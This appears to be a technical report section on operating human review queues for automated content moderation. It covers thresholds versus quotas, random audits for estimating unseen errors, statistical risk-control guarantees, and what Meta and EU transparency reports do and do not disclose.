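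The model can also cast one of the votes, as long as it can't outvote people. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video-labelling system in which predictions between two confidence thresholds go to human annotators, and the model can never form a majority by itself. With a larger panel, the outcome on a contested post is less likely to depend on who was on shift. But a majority vote doesn't establish that the majority read the rule correctly, which whoever writes the policy has to decide.

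## Running and checking a live review queue

Every item in an offline test has a label, but on a live platform, reviewers label only the posts that reach them. The operator therefore has to decide how to select posts for the queue and how to check the rest.

### Fixed threshold or fixed quota

A threshold sends a decision to review when its confidence is below a set value. A quota sends a set number of decisions, such as the day's 50,000 least confident. The two rules can pick the same posts on a normal day, but they respond differently when traffic changes.

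A confidence threshold seems to fix the risk, but the review workload can vary. According to *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, if confidence is perfectly calibrated, automating only the decisions above 0.8 keeps their error rate below 20%. A review quota instead fixes the workload, so the error rate among automated decisions can change.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 20,000 of them harmful, and has enough reviewers to check 50,000. Its threshold sends 40,000 harmless posts and half of the harmful ones to review. The model classifies the other 950,000 on its own, wrongly flagging 5,500 harmless posts and missing 4,000 harmful ones. Then a crisis triples the number of harmful posts, and the new ones resemble the old ones.

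| | Normal day | Surge, fixed threshold | Surge, fixed quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to review | 50,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Posts automated | 950,000 | 970,000 | 990,000 |
| Automated errors | 9,500 | 17,500 | 22,500 |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

(The last column assumes that the model is wrong on a quarter of the 20,000 extra posts it has to automate.)

With the threshold, the backlog grows by 20,000 posts a day unless the platform finds more reviewers. The threshold doesn't keep the risk steady either, because a confident "leave alone" is wrong more often during the surge, when harmful posts are three times as common.

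A surge in harmful posts can also lower the error rate, depending on which mistakes a model makes. We can calculate error rates before any review from the false-alarm and miss rates that Hu reports. If the harmful share rises from 5% to 20%, the error rate of OLMo-2-7B, which misses more than half of harmful posts, rises from 12% to 19%. The error rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything, falls from 81% to 69%. Qwen2.5-32B goes from 18% to 17%, so it makes more errors than OLMo before the surge and fewer during it.

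A quota is also difficult to apply because nobody knows which of the day's posts the model will be least confident about until the day is over. The operator has to set a cut-off from recent traffic and adjust it every hour or so. The cut-off is worth recording because it falls when many uncertain posts arrive. With a fixed threshold, a longer queue gives the same warning. Neither measure reveals confident errors. For example, when MetaHateBERT began flagging harmless mixed-language posts, as described earlier, its review queue got slightly shorter.

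The best default is probably a quota with an alarm that goes off if the cut-off drops too far. The quota keeps the workload manageable, and when the alarm goes off, the operator can bring in more reviewers or temporarily limit the spread of uncertain posts.

### Errors that nobody labels

If people review only low-confidence decisions, the platform learns the review efficiency but not the model's error rate. It therefore can't check whether the queue is beating random selection. These two situations look identical to the reviewers:

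| | Ranking works well | Ranking works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 50,000 reviews | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Errors among 950,000 automated posts | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| Error capture rate | 61% | 14% |

In the second case, the platform wrongly publishes or removes 95,000 posts every day and has no record of these errors. A manager could still reasonably conclude that the queue is working, because 30% of the reviewed decisions are wrong in both cases.

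Retraining on the queue's labels doesn't solve this. If the model confidently allows posts containing a new coded insult, those posts never enter the queue, so the new training data contains no examples of them. A second model trained on the same labels to predict errors will probably rate these posts as safe, because its training data contains no confident errors either.

User reports and appeals catch some confident mistakes, but they aren't a random sample. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that dispute bodies outside the courts overturned 52% of the platform decisions in cases they resolved. Neither figure is an error rate, because people choose which decisions to challenge.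 Someone whose insult stays online has no reason to appeal, so appeals mostly expose false alarms.

### Adding a random audit

The remedy is to give every post a small chance of review, however confident the model is. Posts in the queue get reviewed anyway, so the extra work is reviewing posts the model would otherwise have decided alone.

Suppose the platform spends 48,000 of its reviews on the least confident decisions and 2,000 on a random draw from the other 952,000. The queue turns up 14,600 errors and the audit 21. Adding the two counts would be a mistake, because each audited post stands for 476 posts and each queued post only for itself. The weighted estimate is

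error rate = (errors in queue + (M / n) × errors in audit) / N

where N is the number of posts, M is the number outside the queue and n is the number audited. Here that is (14,600 + 476 × 21) / 1,000,000, or about 2.5%.

The queue therefore captured about 59% of the errors, compared with 4.8% for a random queue of the same size, which is a normalised gain of 57%. The 95% interval for the gain is wide, from roughly 46% to 69%, because the audit contained only 21 errors, but one day's audit is easily enough to show that the score beats chance.

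The audit uses 2,000 reviews that would otherwise go to decisions at the end of the queue. If 20% of those decisions were wrong, reviewing them might have found 400 errors, whereas the audit finds 21. That leaves about 380 more errors uncorrected each day, out of roughly 24,500.

An operator can sample some posts for audit at higher rates than others. To learn about misses, for example, they could audit posts with many views, or posts that users have reported, at ten times the normal rate. They would then weight each labelled post by one divided by its chance of selection. With these weights, the operator can also estimate the whole risk-coverage curve from live data, including at review fractions the platform doesn't currently use.

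Reviewers' mistakes matter more in the audit than in the queue, since nearly all audited decisions are right. If reviewers wrongly overrule 1% of correct decisions, 2,000 audits produce about 20 false errors, which would double the apparent error rate. A second person should therefore check a sample of the agreements and every disagreement, which is manageable because there would be only about 40 disagreements a day. Mixing audited posts into the ordinary queue without a label stops reviewers from treating them differently.

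### How large the audit should be

Suppose 1% of automated decisions are normally wrong and the operator wants to notice if that rate doubles. Auditing about 900 posts is enough for a basic test. On average, they would contain nine errors at the normal rate and 18 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 15 errors would catch the doubling about 80% of the time and go off by mistake about 4% of the time.

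An operator who runs that test every day would get a false alarm about once a month. With 2,000 posts a day, the expected count is 20 errors at a 1% error rate and 40 at 2%. An alarm set at 34 errors would go off by mistake about once a year and catch a doubling on its first day about 85% of the time. This audit uses 4% of the platform's review capacity. Over a week it covers 14,000 posts, which is usually enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.2%.

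Smaller groups are harder to monitor. A language with 1% of the traffic gets only 20 of the 2,000 posts audited each day, so it would take 45 days to collect 900. Auditing 900 posts a week in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 3,100 reviews a day, which this platform could handle. Separate estimates for misses also need larger samples, because 2,000 audited posts would include only about eight missed harmful ones on the normal day described above.

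If an audit of n posts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n by a common rule of thumb, or 0.15% for 2,000 posts.

### Guaranteeing a risk limit

Instead of watching for a rise in errors, an operator can choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a risk limit, an acceptable chance of failure δ and a labelled sample. It sorts the sample by confidence and tries a series of thresholds, halving the range each time. For each threshold it counts the accepted items, m, and the errors among them, k, and solves this equation for b:

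Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, with j running from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. The solution for b is therefore the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample, and the threshold is acceptable if b is below the limit. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the method divides δ by the number of steps in the search.

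To show with 95% confidence that the true error rate at a single threshold is below 1%, a sample of 2,000 automated decisions can contain at most 12 errors, or 0.6%. Geifman and El-Yaniv used half of a set of 10,000 small photographs to choose a threshold for a 2% limit with 99.9% confidence. On the other half, that threshold automated 84.7% of decisions with an error rate of 1.5%.

Conformal risk control promises something slightly different. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes it as a limit on the expected value of a loss, in contrast to methods that limit the error rate among accepted answers with high probability. The loss has to be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk isn't monotone, since withholding a batch of correct decisions raises it. The number of automated errors as a share of all items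 is. For that loss, the method picks the loosest threshold at which

(automated errors + 1) / (items + 1) ≤ limit

With 2,000 labelled items and a 1% limit, conformal risk control allows 19 automated errors. The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so the error rate at any one threshold may exceed the limit. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) points to another framework, learn-then-test, for high-probability limits on losses that aren't monotone. Some recent papers also use the name "conformal risk control" for high-probability methods, so it helps to check which guarantee a paper gives.

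*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the total risk over all automated items from the risk per automated item. If traffic doubles, a 1% limit on errors per automated item allows twice as many errors, while a limit on total errors allows no more than before.

### Separate limits for separate groups

An overall guarantee can hold while one group's error rate is far above the limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small language models on school science questions, using a 10% limit and 95% confidence. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32% when one threshold applied to all questions,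 but neither exceeded it in any trial when each difficulty level had its own threshold.

Part of the 47% failure rate came from defining difficulty by the model's own confidence, but the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials when difficulty was defined by another model's scores. With no shift, it failed in about 10% of trials, twice the guaranteed limit of 5%. The way Salem and colleagues chose the threshold is a more likely cause of these no-shift failures than the small calibration set they blame. They tried 100 thresholds and chose the loosest that passed, without correcting for the number tried, and they judged each one on a limited number of test questions.

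Salem and colleagues' full method guarantees the error limit for every group at once by dividing δ among the groups. It also sets fallback thresholds for questions that a narrower group's threshold has rejected, and calibrates them on those questions alone, which tend to be harder. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. The researchers attribute about 11 points of the drop to dividing δ and the rest to calibrating on the rejected questions. The method also requires more labelled data. To certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence, a platform needs at least 299 labelled decisions without an error, but to certify it for 24 languages at once, it needs at least 615 without an error in each language.

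### A guarantee is not evidence of a good ranking

None of these methods requires an informative confidence score. If a model's error rate is already safely below the limit, a threshold on random numbers will pass, and the platform can automate everything. If the error rate is above the limit, random abstention won't lower it at any coverage. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, notes that with an uninformative score the only valid rule is then to abstain on everything, in which case the platform would automate nothing.

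Salem and colleagues' results include a nearly empty guarantee of this kind. For Qwen3-4B, thresholds on the usual score, based on the probability of the chosen answer, exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, and thresholds on a classifier trained to predict correctness exceeded it in 10%. Comparing only these failure rates would miss that the first score automated 84.9% of answers and the second only 5.0%.

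Coverage is therefore the figure to look at, and it helps to know the best possible value. With a perfect ordering, every reviewed item is an error until none are left, so a model with error rate e can meet a limit α only by abstaining on at least

(e − α) / (1 − α)

of items. Kotte uses this minimum to check whether a limit is realistic before any calibration. We can apply it to Salem and colleagues' single thresholds with no shift and a 10% limit:

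| Model | Error rate | Least possible abstention | Actual abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 8.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 13.7% | 70.6% |

Some of the gap is the safety margin that any finite sample requires. The rest comes from errors that the score ranks too high, and Gemma's score is clearly the worst of the three.

### When the guarantee expires

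These guarantees assume that new posts resemble the labelled ones. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the limit, and the error rate of the automated answers still exceeded the limit in 14. A rule that adjusts the threshold after every answer did no better. But as printed, that rule lowers the threshold when there are too many errors, which automates more answers. If the code does the same, the result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds. A monitor that received a label for every item did better. It certified none of the 16 cases but still automated 65% to 97% of items where the limit was achievable. A platform can't label every item, but a random audit gives it an unbiased sample of those labels.

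Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its selective risk rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating lowered the risk to 6.7% but also cut coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. Noisy labels are less dangerous, but they make the model abstain more. With 10% of the calibration labels flipped, it answered only 8.5% of questions. An operator should therefore recalibrate after every change to the model, the prompt or the policy, using carefully checked labels.

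### What Meta has disclosed

In 2025, Meta said it was using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. This applies a confidence threshold to the queue itself. If a model wrongly clears a post, reviewers lose the chance to catch the violation, so the cleared posts need their own audit. Meta's announcement gave no error rate for them.

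In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and required more confidence before removing posts, in some cases with several layers of review. It said these changes had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the end of 2024 and March 2025. Those mistakes are mainly false alarms, and requiring more confidence reduces them partly by letting more harmful posts through. Meta said the prevalence of violating content had stayed about the same for all but two types.

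In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would rely less on contractors. In a statement quoted by RTÉ, the company said that people would still review content, but that AI was better suited to repetitive reviews and to areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Changing tactics also produce confident misses, so a random audit would be especially useful in these areas. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models learned partly from human decisions on appeals, which contain few misses. One insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said there was too little oversight for such a quick rollout.

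Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was wrong. It also reports prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Estimating prevalence requires labeling a sample of ordinary views, so Meta presumably already has much of what it needs to audit its automated decisions.

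### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these down by official language. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content" for each type of system, explain how they calculated them, and count the measures taken solely by automated means. Reporting the accuracy of their human reviewers is optional. The largest platforms' first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. They were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

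Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large platforms. The table gives the overall figures they collected. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, they also determine what share of those posts broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

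We used this to calculate the last column.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% at most |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
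| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's systems scored 98.9% for accuracy even though they caught almost none of the violating posts. Only about 1% of the posts broke the rules, so a system that removed nothing would have scored the same. TikTok's figures fit a set in which nearly every post broke the rules, so its accuracy can't be compared with YouTube's. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same decisions, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 89%. Averaging over countries or systems might explain some of these oddities.

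The language breakdown was also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Even the extent of automation is uncertain. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, TikTok marked 91% of its actions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation.

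Even if every platform filled in the forms perfectly, an outsider couldn't use these disclosures to compare confidence-based review with random review. Precision gives the error rate of automated removals, but the count of automated measures leaves out the far more numerous decisions to leave a post alone. The forms also have no fields for why a post went to a person, what the model had decided before the review, or how often the reviewer changed that decision. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the review efficiency or compare it with the model's overall error rate.

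### Figures an operator should report

A platform could make the comparison possible without publishing any posts or individual confidence scores. For each reporting period, it would need to give:

- the number of items the model decided, the number sent to review for low confidence, and the threshold or quota that selected them
- the number of those reviewed decisions that were wrong, split into false alarms and misses
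- the size of the random audit, how it was drawn, and the false alarms and misses it found
- the estimated error capture rate and normalised gain over random review, with intervals
- the reviewers' own error rate, measured by a second check, for the queue and the audit separately
- the median wait for review and the size of the backlog
- the same figures for each language and type of content with a large enough audit
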